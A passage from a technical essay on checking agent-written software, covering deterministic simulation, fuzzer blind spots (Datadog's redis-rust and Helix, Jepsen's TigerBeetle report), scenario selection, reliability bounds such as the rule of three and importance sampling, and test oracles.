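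Each virtual machine uses only one processor core, because the order of events across several cores is hard to control. A processor with 96 cores can run 96 separate machines. Threads still take turns inside each machine, and Antithesis can interfere with their order, for instance by giving one thread almost no time to run. It can also return to an earlier moment and try different continuations, such as one with a network failure and one without. An automatic search uses this to look for unusual states without starting every run from the beginning.

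The hypervisor covers third-party libraries that a built-in simulator might miss. It still needs a substitute for anything outside the virtual machine, such as Stripe, so the accuracy of that substitute matters here too. Antithesis now promotes its product as a check that coding agents' work must pass before the agents can declare it finished. The company says this finds rare bugs in minutes, but gives no comparative figures.

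Agents affect the choice between the two approaches for a new program. The effort of designing a whole system around a simulator matters less if agents can write both the system and the simulator, provided that somebody checks the simulator.

### Datadog's two agent-built systems

Keles and colleagues, engineers at Datadog, tried this with two substantial systems. The first was redis-rust, an imitation of Redis, which keeps data in memory for fast access. A single agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.5, produced a working server within a few hours. The server compiled and passed its tests, but many details were subtly wrong. For example, some error messages were plausible but differed from those of Redis.

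The engineers then added checks one at a time, each to catch something the earlier ones had missed. They first ran a plain lookup table beside the server and compared every answer. This caught basic mistakes but not timing faults, so they added deterministic simulation with injected faults. The simulation needed invariants, which led them to write specifications in TLA+, a language for describing a system's possible states and the steps between them. They used Kani, a verification tool, to prove properties of how the servers merge their copies of the data, for cases up to a fixed size. They also ran Redis's own compatibility tests and a check for linearizability, which means every operation appears to happen at a single moment between its request and its reply.

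A pass on that last check needs careful reading because *redis-rust* is linearizable on one server but deliberately not across several, where a read may reach a server before an earlier write does, according to nerdsane's public notes for the project. The listed runs on one, three and five servers showed no violations, but violations can occur under heavier load, and the project's automatic tests allow them as expected behaviour. The notes also warn against using redis-rust in production.

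All these checks missed excessive memory use that appeared in staging, a rehearsal environment that resembles production. When the engineers gave redis-rust the same workload as a group of Redis 8.4 servers, its response times were similar, but it used eight times as much memory. One cause was that the program reserved 512 buffers of 8 KB each at startup, a setting tuned to a narrow speed benchmark. The simulation didn't catch this because it tested whether answers were correct, which doesn't depend on how much memory the program uses. Within minutes of seeing the measurements, the agent proposed and made three changes that cut memory use by 87%, to about the same level as Redis.

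Helix, the second system, is a streaming service compatible with Kafka, which stores streams of messages and delivers them to other programs. Several agents built it, mainly Claude Code and Codex. This time the engineers stated the core invariants before the agents wrote code, including what must survive a crash and when the system may acknowledge a message. They arranged the checks in layers:

| Layer | Time | What it covers |
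|---|---|---|
| TLA+ specification | 2 minutes to read | The permitted states, steps and invariants |
| Deterministic simulation | About 5 seconds a run | The production code, with random events and injected faults |
| Model checking with Stateright | 30–60 seconds | Every reachable state of a model of the system |
| Bounded proof with Kani | About 60 seconds | Every case up to a fixed size |
| Measurements and benchmarks | Seconds to minutes | The running system |

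Most daily testing ran in simulation. The initial target was 500 passing seeds for each component, which takes about 42 minutes of computing at 5 seconds a run.

One of these runs exposed the data-loss fault that unit tests miss. The fault was in the write-ahead log, which records changes on disk before the system relies on them so that it can recover after a crash. The agent's code discarded its copy in memory before the disk had confirmed the write, so when the simulator made the write fail, the code had no data left to retry with. The agent replayed the seed, traced the failure to the responsible line and changed the code to copy-on-write, which leaves the original data in place while the program works on a copy.

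Once every component passed its 500 seeds, the team ran 10 million seeds across all components. At 5 seconds each, these would take one processor about 19 months, so the team must have spread them over many processors. It then tested the whole system against further invariants: programs can read every acknowledged message, a reader's position only moves forward, and a change of lead server does not lose any writes.

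The simulation also let the agents propose and test optimisations. They ran the full set of simulations on each change and kept it only if it passed and made the system faster. Helix eventually reached about 93% of the disk's peak throughput. In staging, it handled a stream of about 10,000 messages a second, and a typical write took 22.2 milliseconds, compared with 116 milliseconds on the existing Kafka cluster.

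These results are impressive, but they are mostly evidence about staging. Keles and colleagues don't report how many faults appeared after the simulations passed, and they acknowledge that incomplete invariants can create false confidence. The layers only partly protect against this. The team generated the specifications from its design documents and reused the same invariants in the simulation, the model checker and the proofs, so an invariant missing from the specification could be missing from all three.

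Anthropic's later *How Datadog built a “universal machine tool” for Claude Code* (2026) reports that Helix worked within days, with one person steering the agent, but preparing it for production took much longer and involved more people. The rollout was still under way in July 2026. The admission about production is credible because Anthropic makes Claude Code and has an interest in a success story. Datadog has since built Temper, in which agents write specifications instead of application code. Temper checks each specification in four ways, including seeded simulation with injected faults, and then runs the system it describes.

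### What a number of seeds is worth

The strength of the evidence from ten million passing seeds depends on how the simulator uses them. Burckhardt and colleagues designed a scheduler with a provable minimum chance of finding a bug.

A bug's depth, *d*, is the smallest number of ordering constraints needed to trigger it. The double charge by two threads has depth 2 because thread X must look up the key before thread Y stores it, and Y must look it up before X stores it. The order of the other steps doesn't matter.

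Their scheduler makes very few random choices:

1. Give each of the *n* threads a random priority.
2. Pick *d* − 1 of the run's *k* steps at random.
3. Always run the thread with the highest priority that isn't waiting for something.
4. On reaching one of the chosen steps, drop the current thread to a priority below all the starting ones.

The scheduler can trigger the double charge by lowering just one thread's priority once. Suppose Y starts with the lowest priority, which happens with probability 1/*n*. X runs first and looks up the key. The chosen step has a probability of at least 1/*k* of falling between X's lookup and X's store. If it does, X drops below Y. Y then looks up the key, finds nothing and sends a charge instruction. X later resumes and sends another. The probability of this sequence is at least 1/(*nk*).

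In general, a single run finds a bug of depth *d* with probability

*p* ≥ 1/(*n* · *k*^(*d*−1))

The chance that *m* independent runs all miss it is at most (1 − *p*)^*m*. Setting this to 5% gives *m* of about 3/*p*. For 3 threads and 1,000 steps:

| Depth of the bug | Guaranteed chance per run | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 in 3,000 | About 9,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,000,000 | About 9 million |

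If each run took 5 seconds, as in Helix, one processor would need about half a day for 9,000 runs and well over a year for 9 million. Each further constraint multiplies the work by the number of steps.

The guarantee is a worst case, and the scheduler often does better because many bugs can happen in more than one way. In the compression program Pbzip2, it triggered a known bug in 70% of runs, although the guarantee was 0.01%. In a queue that shares work among threads, however, it succeeded in 0.2% of runs.

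Ordinary random seeds offer no such guarantee when the scheduler simply picks the next thread at random at every step. Burckhardt and colleagues give an example in which a bug appears only if one of two threads completes 22 steps before the other takes its first. Random choice at every step produces that order about once in 4 million runs. The priority scheduler produces it in half of all runs, because it only has to give the right thread the higher priority.

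So the number of seeds alone doesn't determine the probability of finding a bug. Keles and colleagues don't say how Helix's simulator chose its orders. Even with the priority scheduler, 500 seeds would guarantee only a 15% chance of finding a particular bug of depth 2 in a component with 3 threads and 1,000 steps. The actual chance may have been much higher, especially because Datadog's engineers deliberately widened the gaps in which operations could interfere with each other.

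The bound also assumes that the test supplies the right inputs. If no run sends the request that triggers a bug, more seeds won't find it.

### The bugs Jepsen found in TigerBeetle

TigerBeetle is a good test of simulation because its developers had relied heavily on simulation. They had about 20 fuzzers (programs that generate random test inputs), including a simulator of the whole cluster. They hired Kyle Kingsbury, who tests distributed systems under the name Jepsen, to look for bugs the fuzzers had missed. Kingsbury tested versions 0.16.11 to 0.16.30 on real operating systems instead of in a deterministic simulator, while crashing servers, breaking network connections, changing clocks and corrupting files.

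The most serious finding was that searches with two or more conditions routinely left out results, even in clusters with no faults. One search for transfers with a given ledger number and code returned one transfer instead of nine. For a bank, a transfer missing from search results could be a serious error even if the transfer is safely stored.

TigerBeetle answers such a search by going through two lists sorted by time, one for each condition, and finding the entries that appear in both. If one list jumps ahead, the other skips forward to catch up. The bug was in the skipping, which could make the program treat a list as finished when it still had entries left.

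All four fuzzers that ran searches missed the bug. TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) explains that two of them never combined conditions. The other two did, but to make the number of results predictable, their developers prepared a set of searches in advance and made each transfer match exactly one of them. A transfer that met one condition of a search therefore met the others too. The lists of transfers for each condition always matched, so the program never had to skip, and no seed could expose the bug.

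Kingsbury had instead written a separate model of TigerBeetle's documented behaviour, more than 1,600 lines long, and compared its results with the database's. TigerBeetle's developers then rewrote their search fuzzer in a similar way, using random transfers, random searches and a detailed model to check the results. The new fuzzer easily reproduced the bug.

Other problems escaped for different reasons:

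| Problem | Why the simulation missed it | What TigerBeetle changed |
|---|---|---|
| A server crashed after a single bit changed in unused space on its disk | The simulator corrupted whole disk sectors, never single bits | It added single-byte errors to the simulator, and servers now repair the damage |
| Servers crashed during upgrades, through three separate bugs | The fuzzers didn't test upgrades from one version to another | It fixed two, documented how to avoid the third and planned more upgrade tests |
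| The failure of one server could raise response times from under a millisecond to ten seconds | The simulation tests apparently didn't measure speed under faults | It added performance tests to the simulator and redesigned how servers pass data along |

The disk crash shows that a larger fault can miss a bug that a smaller one exposes. TigerBeetle protects its data with checksums, numbers calculated from the data that reveal changes. When the simulator corrupted a whole sector, the checksum no longer matched and the server repaired the sector. But the checksum didn't cover the unused space, so a single changed bit there went undetected until a later check that the space contained only zeros failed and stopped the server.

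Kingsbury found seven crashes in all, including two in the database's Java client library. The simulator imitates the cluster, so it probably didn't test that library. The only other error in the data that users received was a wrong timestamp in a debugging feature that TigerBeetle had added for these tests.

TigerBeetle paid for the study, but the report does not flatter the company. It is still favourable about simulation overall. From version 0.16.26 onwards, the results were consistent with TigerBeetle's strict promises about transaction order, even when the tests combined crashes, network failures and disk corruption. Kingsbury credits much of this to the company's simulations and other automated tests, which caught many serious bugs before and during the study. Several of the crashes reported came from overcautious safety checks that stopped a server when no data were in danger.

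By version 0.16.45, TigerBeetle had dealt with every issue except that clients retry requests forever, which was a deliberate choice. TigerBeetle's *March in TigerLand* (2026) reports that the developers later added several more fuzzers when they overhauled how servers route data within a cluster. After the missed search bug, they advised running simple fuzzers that sample widely alongside the specialised ones, because a fuzzer that stops finding bugs may only have exhausted the states it can reach.

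## Choosing scenarios and counting passes

TigerBeetle's search fuzzers missed a serious bug because the searches their developers had prepared could not expose it, however many seeds they ran. The choice of runs also determines what a team can conclude from a count of passes. To estimate how often customers will meet a failure, the team needs runs that resemble real use, or it must know exactly how they differ from it.

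### From a story to a single run

Willison traces StrongDM's scenarios to Cem Kaner, a software-testing researcher who wrote about scenario testing in 2003. DevelopSense's *scenarios aint just use cases* (2014) gives Kaner's definition of a scenario as a hypothetical story that helps a person think through a complex system. In *Pattern*, Kaner lists four attributes of a good scenario test: a real user would attempt it, it combines two or more features, testers can easily tell whether the program passed, and somebody with power would care if it failed.

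For the payment service, the story might be that a customer's phone loses signal while she is buying a train ticket, so she taps "pay" again and expects to be charged once. A simulator can't run this story until someone decides how long the signal was gone and what the service was doing at the time.

Engineers who test automated cars have a standard way to fill in such details. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) describes scenarios at three levels. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a car following a truck round a bend on a two-lane motorway. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and their ranges, such as the lane width, the radius of the bend and the positions of the vehicles. "Following" becomes the condition that the truck is further along the lane than the car. A concrete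 scenario fixes one value for every parameter and is the only kind that can be run.

The payment retry looks like this at the three levels, if the service runs as three replicas (copies on separate machines):

- Functional: a client asks the service to charge a customer, gets no reply and retries, while replicas may crash.
- Logical: the delay before each retry is 0 to 30 seconds, the client retries one to three times, and up to two replicas crash, each at some moment in the first 30 seconds. No replica crashes twice.
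- Concrete: the delay is 10 seconds, the client retries twice, and replica 2 crashes 0.251 seconds after the first request.

A test case also needs pass and fail criteria, as *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) explains. Here the run passes if the processor's ledger shows exactly one charge for the order.

If the simulator measures time in whole milliseconds and uses the same delay before every retry, the logical scenario contains about 243 trillion concrete ones. Running them all at a thousand per second would take more than 7,000 years, and each can have many different thread orders depending on the seed, so the team has to choose which to run. Menzel and colleagues allow engineers to give each range a probability distribution and to state how the parameters depend on one another. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) likewise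 describes how testers can sample concrete scenarios from logical ones.

### Four ways of choosing runs

A person, or an agent working from the requirements, can write each test case individually. These cases are easy to understand, and a failure usually points to a particular requirement. Kaner recommends scenario tests for finding faults in the requirements themselves and faults that arise when features interact, after simpler tests have tested each feature alone. But he says it is common to hear of scenario-driven testing that exercised only 30% of a program's lines, and that scenarios often neglect ordinary user errors.

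Writing more cases soon stops being practical. Kaner describes a network product with 752 million valid combinations of browser, operating system and hardware. At 90 minutes for each manual test, testing them all would take about 129,000 years. He suggests picking combinations that are harsh but that real customers have. Testers can also pick representative values systematically, for example from both ends of each range, but Menzel and colleagues point out that this gives no meaningful measure of coverage.

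A pass rate over hand-written cases is also weak evidence of how often the software will fail for customers. McCarthy reports that StrongDM's team measures "satisfaction", the fraction of observed runs through all the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. If 2 of 100 equally weighted scenarios always fail and the rest always pass, satisfaction is 98%, whether those two describe half of all real payments or one payment a year.

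An operational profile supplies the missing frequencies. Musa (1999) gives the example of a telephone system in which 18% of operations are answered voice calls without a pager, 17% are unanswered voice calls without a pager, and 15% are fax calls. Testers choose runs at random in these proportions, so each situation comes up about as often in testing as in use.

Many situations take several steps. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes a usage model for them, which lists the states a user can be in and the probability of each move between states. Suppose 2% of payment requests time out, but a retry after a timeout has a 30% chance of timing out again because the network is still down. Two timeouts in a row then happen in 0.6% of payments. A tester who drew each timeout independently at 2% would produce the pair in only 0.04% of runs, one-fifteenth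 of the real rate.

Random generation needs no such data. A program draws values from the ranges, usually with equal probability, and so produces combinations that nobody thought of. But the share of runs that fail then depends on how the program draws them. Suppose the service charges twice whenever the first retry arrives within 0.3 seconds. With delays spread evenly from 0 to 30 seconds, 1% of runs fail. Customers will never meet this fault if the app always waits ten seconds before it retries, but they may meet it far more than 1% of the time if impatient customers can tap "pay" twice.

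In a search for failures, the result of each run guides the choice of the next. A tool looking for the double charge could measure the time between the service storing the key and the retry arriving, and keep adjusting the delay to shorten that gap until the retry arrives first. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, applied a search to Baidu's Apollo driving software, in scenarios reconstructed from real crashes in China. The search found 84% of the safety-critical scenarios, including 97% of the crashes, and did substantially better than random testing.

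"Coverage" means something different for each method:

| Way of choosing runs | What coverage means | Whether the share of failing runs estimates the failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written cases | The share of requirements, or lines of code, that the cases exercise | No |
| Sampling from the operational profile | The share of real use that the profile describes | Yes, if the profile is right |
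| Random generation | The share of the ranges, the code or the program's states that the runs have reached | Only if real use follows the generator's distribution |
| Search for failures | The share of all failing runs that the search has found | No |

Calculating Zhou's 84% requires a count of all the dangerous scenarios. Researchers can get that count in an experiment with a limited set of scenarios, but a team with a new payment service doesn't know how many failing runs there are to find.

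Testing a sample of cases from a range gives better evidence about the rest when similar cases produce similar results. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume, for a test of basic driving skills, that a car which passes one case will very probably pass slightly different ones. They also assume that the more dangerous the case, the smaller the differences over which this holds. They therefore place test cases closer together where the risk is high, and calculate a level of confidence for the whole range if the car passes every test case.

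The assumption is reasonable for braking, since a car that stops for a pedestrian 20 metres away will probably also stop for one 21 metres away. Software often responds less smoothly to small changes. After the agent's first repair in the power-failure example, the payment service survived a power cut at 251 milliseconds but still charged the customer twice if the power failed at 240 milliseconds.

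### Why a search gives no failure rate

A search favors scenarios that are likely to fail, so the share of its runs that fail depends on how well it searches. If a better search finds twice as many failures in the same program, the program has not become less reliable.

In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (1998), Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues compare "debug testing", which probes for defects, with "operational testing", which samples from the profile. They conclude that debug testing gives no technically defensible figure for the reliability of the repaired program. It also doesn't always produce the more reliable program. Suppose the payment service has two faults. One causes a failure once in 10 million uses, in a case testers always check. The other causes a failure once in 1,000 uses, in a case no tester thinks to check. Debug testing finds the rare fault, and repairing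 it lowers the failure rate from 0.0010001 to 0.001. Ten thousand runs sampled from the profile would almost certainly miss the rare fault but trigger the common one about ten times.

Frankl and colleagues also find cases in which probing for defects works better, and they measure a fault's importance only by how often it causes a failure. A very rare fault that could empty a customer's account is still worth searching for. Simulated runs take few enough resources that a team can use both methods, as long as it keeps their results separate and calculates the failure rate only from the runs it drew from the profile.

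### What a clean record allows

Suppose a team draws *n* independent runs from a correct profile and none of them fails. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the standard formula for the margin of error does not work when the observed failure rate is zero. A bound on the failure rate is still easy to derive.

Let *p* be the probability that one use fails. A single run passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* runs pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

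(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the real failure rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than one in twenty tests of *n* runs would end without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Winkler and colleagues credit it to papers from 1981 and 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

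| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on failures per use | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | 3 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1 |

So 10,000 passes can't rule out 300 failures a day, though the true number may be zero. At 5,000 scenarios an hour, roughly the pace McCarthy describes, a team would finish 10,000 runs in two hours but would need 25 days for the 3 million in the last row.

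Datadog's simulator injects faults, so its runs follow a different distribution from real use. Its 10 million passing seeds would bound the failure rate at 0.0000003 if each were a random draw from real use, but the count can't be converted directly into failures per customer. The runs may be better evidence than ordinary runs about crashes and failed disk writes.

### Making rare conditions common

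The rule of three requires many runs when harm depends on a rare condition. Suppose a replica crashes during a payment once in 100,000 uses. Ten thousand draws from the profile have about a 90% chance of containing no such crash, so testers would learn almost nothing about how the service handles one.

Importance sampling solves this by making the condition common in the test and then counting each failure for less. In the form that Liu and colleagues use, slightly simplified, the estimated failure rate is

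*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ) *f*(*x*ᵢ), with *w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th run, and *f* is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes. *P*(*x*) is the probability of the run in real use, *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test, and *w*(*x*) is the weight.

Suppose the team raises the probability of a crash from 0.00001 to 0.1 and changes nothing else in the profile. Of 10,000 runs, 200 fail, and a replica crashed in all 200.

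1. Each failure has a weight of 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001.
2. The weights of the 200 failures add up to 0.02.
3. Dividing by 10,000 runs gives an estimated failure rate of 0.000002.

A second calculation confirms this. About 1,000 runs contained a crash and 200 of them failed, so a crash leads to a failure about 20% of the time. Multiplying 20% by the real probability of a crash gives 0.000002. At a million uses a day, that is two failures a day, whereas the raw failure rate of 2% would suggest 20,000. The 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 14% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 100 million runs to produce 200 failures.

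The method speeds up the test only for the condition the team chose. About 9,000 of the runs contained no crash, and all of them passed. By the rule of three, failures without a crash could still occur at a rate as high as 3/9,000, or about 330 a day. That bound is loose compared with the team's fairly precise estimate of two a day for failures with a crash.

The estimate also depends on *P*. If *P* is based on replicas crashing during one payment in 100,000, but they actually crash during one in 10,000, the real failure rate is ten times the estimate. The team must also avoid making any dangerous condition too rare in the test. For example, if a condition occurs in 1% of real uses but only 0.01% of test runs, each failure under it has a weight of 100, so one failure adds 0.01 to an estimate based on 10,000 runs.

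Importance sampling and search both concentrate on dangerous runs, but with importance sampling the team knows the probability with which it chose each run. When a search keeps adjusting its parameters towards failure, those probabilities are usually unknown, so the team can't calculate the weights.

### Failure rates too low to test

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA, argues that testing cannot establish failure rates as low as systems such as aircraft controls need. It starts from a requirement of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, or an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years, on average, to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

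Extrapolating from the bugs engineers have already fixed does not avoid the need for impractically long tests. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement. Each bug would cause failures less often than the one before, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

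Another idea is to write three versions of the program separately and use the output that most of them agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Agents have made extra versions easy to produce, but those versions can still share a flaw. All 42 of the agent-written DNS resolvers, for example, lacked the same defence.

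Engineers also cannot establish independence by testing the versions together for a while. Butler and Finelli give the example of three versions that fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably not reveal this, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

Butler and Finelli do accept an exception for slow systems. If a test takes 0.1 seconds per input, the expected time to the first failure depends on how many inputs the system handles in use:

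| Inputs in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 16 months |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

They considered this little help for flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second.

The payment service also handles many inputs, but its requirement is much weaker. If the company will accept one double charge a year at a million uses a day, the failure rate must be below about 2.7 in a billion, which takes about 1.1 billion clean runs to establish. At 5 seconds a run, as in Datadog's Helix, that is 174 years on one processor or about two months on a thousand. This is a lot of computing, but it is possible. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but probably not practical in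 every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, is more cautious and concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest.

### Accelerated testing of automated cars

Driving researchers have the same problem, because even human drivers rarely crash. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the US average as 1.9 crashes per million miles. At that rate, a developer may need hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary driving to show that each new version of a car is as safe as a human driver.

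The researchers applied importance sampling to the surrounding traffic. The simulated cars around the tested car mostly drive as people do, but at selected moments the simulator raises the probability that one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in, and records that probability. A drive consists of many steps, so its weight is the product of *P*/*q* over all of them. A neural network learned which move to make and when. Most moments in traffic are uneventful and don't help it learn, so the researchers trained it only on the critical ones. In a related experiment, this meant discarding 99.3% of the steps.

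On a simulated two-lane motorway, ordinary sampling needed 190 million short drives to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. The accelerated method needed about 91,000, roughly 2,100 times fewer. The tested car crashed in 0.32% of the accelerated drives, about 20,000 times its crash rate of 0.0000158% in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the two methods' estimates of the crash rate agreed.

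This is a good answer to part of Butler and Finelli's argument. The same speed-up would cut their 114 years on 10,000 copies to about three weeks, so running time alone no longer rules out testing. But Feng and colleagues have not shown that the method works at such low failure rates. Each of their drives covered 400 metres, so at 100 km/h their crash rate comes to about 4 in 100,000 per hour. Butler and Finelli would class that as moderate reliability, which can be tested, but their strictest requirement is several hundred thousand times lower. At that level, testers would need the real probabilities of events that perhaps nobody has recorded, and the method would not speed up the search for failures they hadn't anticipated.

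The most recent results are for a much less safe driving system, the open-source Autoware.Universe. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban test track and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. An earlier estimate for the same software, in *TeraSim* (2025), was 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. Much of the drop in the ratio comes from the human benchmark, which rose from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles.

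A car that crashes about every 330 miles doesn't really need accelerated testing, since a few thousand miles of ordinary simulated driving would reveal the crashes. The study is more useful for the faults it found. In one, the car replanned its path round a vehicle entering a roundabout and got stuck, but only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other. The developers then fixed this. Such a position would be hard to guess, which is a reason to generate traffic as well as write cases by hand.

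Liu and colleagues also had to build an operational profile of human error, since ordinary driving records contain very few crashes. Each simulated driver has a small chance of ignoring a nearby vehicle for a while. The researchers adjusted the probabilities of different errors until the mix of crash types resembled real statistics. Simulated human drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan. The match is only somewhat encouraging because the researchers had tuned the traffic to crash data. They also gave the driving software the true positions of surrounding objects, so its crash rate doesn't reflect errors in detecting them.

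A payment team could build its profile in a similar way. Ordinary logs show how often customers retry, but the team would have to estimate how often rare crashes happen from incident records. Its estimate of the failure rate would be only as reliable as those records.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The *n* in 3/*n* counts independent runs. Suppose a team has 100 scenarios and runs each 100 times. If the team reuses the same seeds, a deterministic simulator will repeat the same 100 runs, and the bound is 3/100, not 3/10,000. New seeds vary the timing and the faults, which helps reveal failures that depend on them. But if failure depends mainly on which scenario the customer is in, the team still has only about 100 independent observations.

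Butler and Finelli's calculation also assumes that the probability of failure is constant over time. A service that gradually runs out of memory could pass a million short runs and still fail after a week of use, so some runs have to be long.

An error in the profile can change the bound considerably. Suppose payments from a new type of card make up 10% of real use but only 1% of the simulated runs. In 10,000 clean runs, about 100 use the new card, so up to 3% of those payments could fail. That is 0.3% of all payments, or 3,000 failures a day, ten times the limit of 300 calculated by applying the rule of three to all the runs together. A team can guard against this by calculating a separate bound for each important group of uses.

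Both the rule of three and importance sampling apply to one fixed version of the code. Suppose run 6,001 fails, the agent repairs the fault, and the next 4,000 runs pass. The 6,000 earlier passes came from a different version, so the bound for the new one is 3/4,000, or 750 failures a day. If the repair changed only a few lines, the earlier passes are still some evidence, but the formula can't include them. The new runs also need to be fresh draws from the profile, since an agent that keeps editing until a fixed set of runs passes has used that set to choose its code.

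Finally, the bound applies to failures in the simulator. Let *d* be the share of uses in which the simulated run passes but the real one does harm. Then

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + *d*

If the twin of the card processor hides a double charge in one use out of 1,000, *d* is 0.001. After 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the real failure rate is 0.0013, or 1,300 failures a day at a million uses a day. Another million clean runs would lower the bound only to about 1,003 failures a day. The team would do better to spend that time comparing the twin with the live processor.

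## Deciding whether a simulated run succeeded

A count of passes means little unless the tester can tell a pass from a failure. A simulator records what happened in a run, including the messages, the stored data and their timing, but not whether those events were correct. An oracle decides that, and testers call the difficulty of finding a reliable one the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) notes that the other parts of a test (the input, the program and its output) are usually easy to set up.

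### A double charge behind correct replies

Suppose the agent's payment service makes a new key each time it repeats an instruction to the card processor. In one run, the simulator drops one of the processor's replies:

| Simulated time | Event | Processor's ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The app asks the service to charge €40 for order 17 | Nothing |
| 0.1 s | The service sends a charge instruction with key P1 | Nothing |
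| 0.3 s | The processor takes the money, and its reply gets lost | €40 |
| 10.3 s | The service repeats the instruction with key P2 | €40 |
| 10.5 s | The processor takes the money and replies "succeeded, €40" | €40 and €40 |
| 10.6 s | The service replies to the app "order 17 paid, €40" | €40 and €40 |

In this run, the processor charged the customer €40 twice. The service never received confirmation of the first charge, so its database holds only one payment. Every reply is accurate and in the right format, since the processor did take €40 and the app sent one request and got one confirmation. An oracle that checks only the replies, or even the service's database, will pass the run.

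The fault is visible only in the processor's ledger. A real processor's ledger belongs to another company, but a tester can open a simulated twin's ledger at any time. The tester still has to think to look there and know what the ledger should contain.

### Invariants

The invariant "no order ever has more than one charge in the ledger" stops this run at 10.5 seconds. Invariants don't require anyone to work out the right outcome of each run in advance, but they cover only what someone thought to write down. A service that charges €4 for a €40 order, or never charges anyone, would still satisfy this invariant.

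Engineers can catch an idle service by adding a rule that requires progress. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes tests of ShardStore, a storage program for Amazon's S3 cloud service, that include such a rule. The first rule is that any data ShardStore has reported as saved must be readable after a crash. The second is that ShardStore must report all its data as saved after a normal shutdown. Without the second rule, a program that never reported anything as saved would pass.

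### A simple model run alongside

A reference model is a much simpler program that works out the expected result of each run. For the payment service, it could be a table of keys and a list of charges. The model adds a charge and stores the result if a key is new, and otherwise returns the stored result. It needs no network, disk or threads, so a person can read all of it. The tester sends the same random sequence of requests to the model and the service, then compares the replies and the charges after each step. This catches the €4 charge as well as the double one.

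ShardStore has about 44,000 lines of code, and its reference models have 450. One model uses an ordinary lookup table in place of a complicated structure on disk. Before every deployment, Bornholt and colleagues run tens of millions of random sequences of operations and compare ShardStore's results with those of the models. These comparisons, together with separate checks on thread order, kept 16 issues from reaching production.

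Injected failures make the comparison harder. If the app's request times out and the app never retries, the ledger may correctly contain zero charges or one. A model that allows only one charge will raise false alarms. Bornholt and colleagues relax the comparison after a disk failure, so that a read may return nothing but never the wrong data. The payment tester could similarly accept zero charges or one, but never two. A relaxed check misses some faults, such as a service that abandons every payment after a slow reply, so Bornholt and colleagues also run the tests without injected failures, where the strict comparison applies.

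The model can also be wrong. Two of the 16 issues were mistakes in ShardStore's reference models. The engineers had no model for some questions. For example, they couldn't automatically test what happens when the disk fills up, because they had no good way to calculate how much space a correct program should use. Datadog's redis-rust simulation similarly checked the program's answers but missed its excessive memory use.

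Amazon also used this method for Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024, *How We Built Cedar*). The team wrote the model in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and found four bugs while proving properties of the model. They then compared the model with the production code on millions of random inputs and found ten more. The proofs make the model more trustworthy, but only for the properties they cover.

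### Comparison with another run or another program

Cedar's engineers had no model of the parser, which turns a written policy into a form the computer can use, so they printed a policy as text, parsed the text and checked that they got the original policy back. This check found six bugs without anyone specifying what the parser should produce. A metamorphic relation is a required relationship between the results of two related runs.

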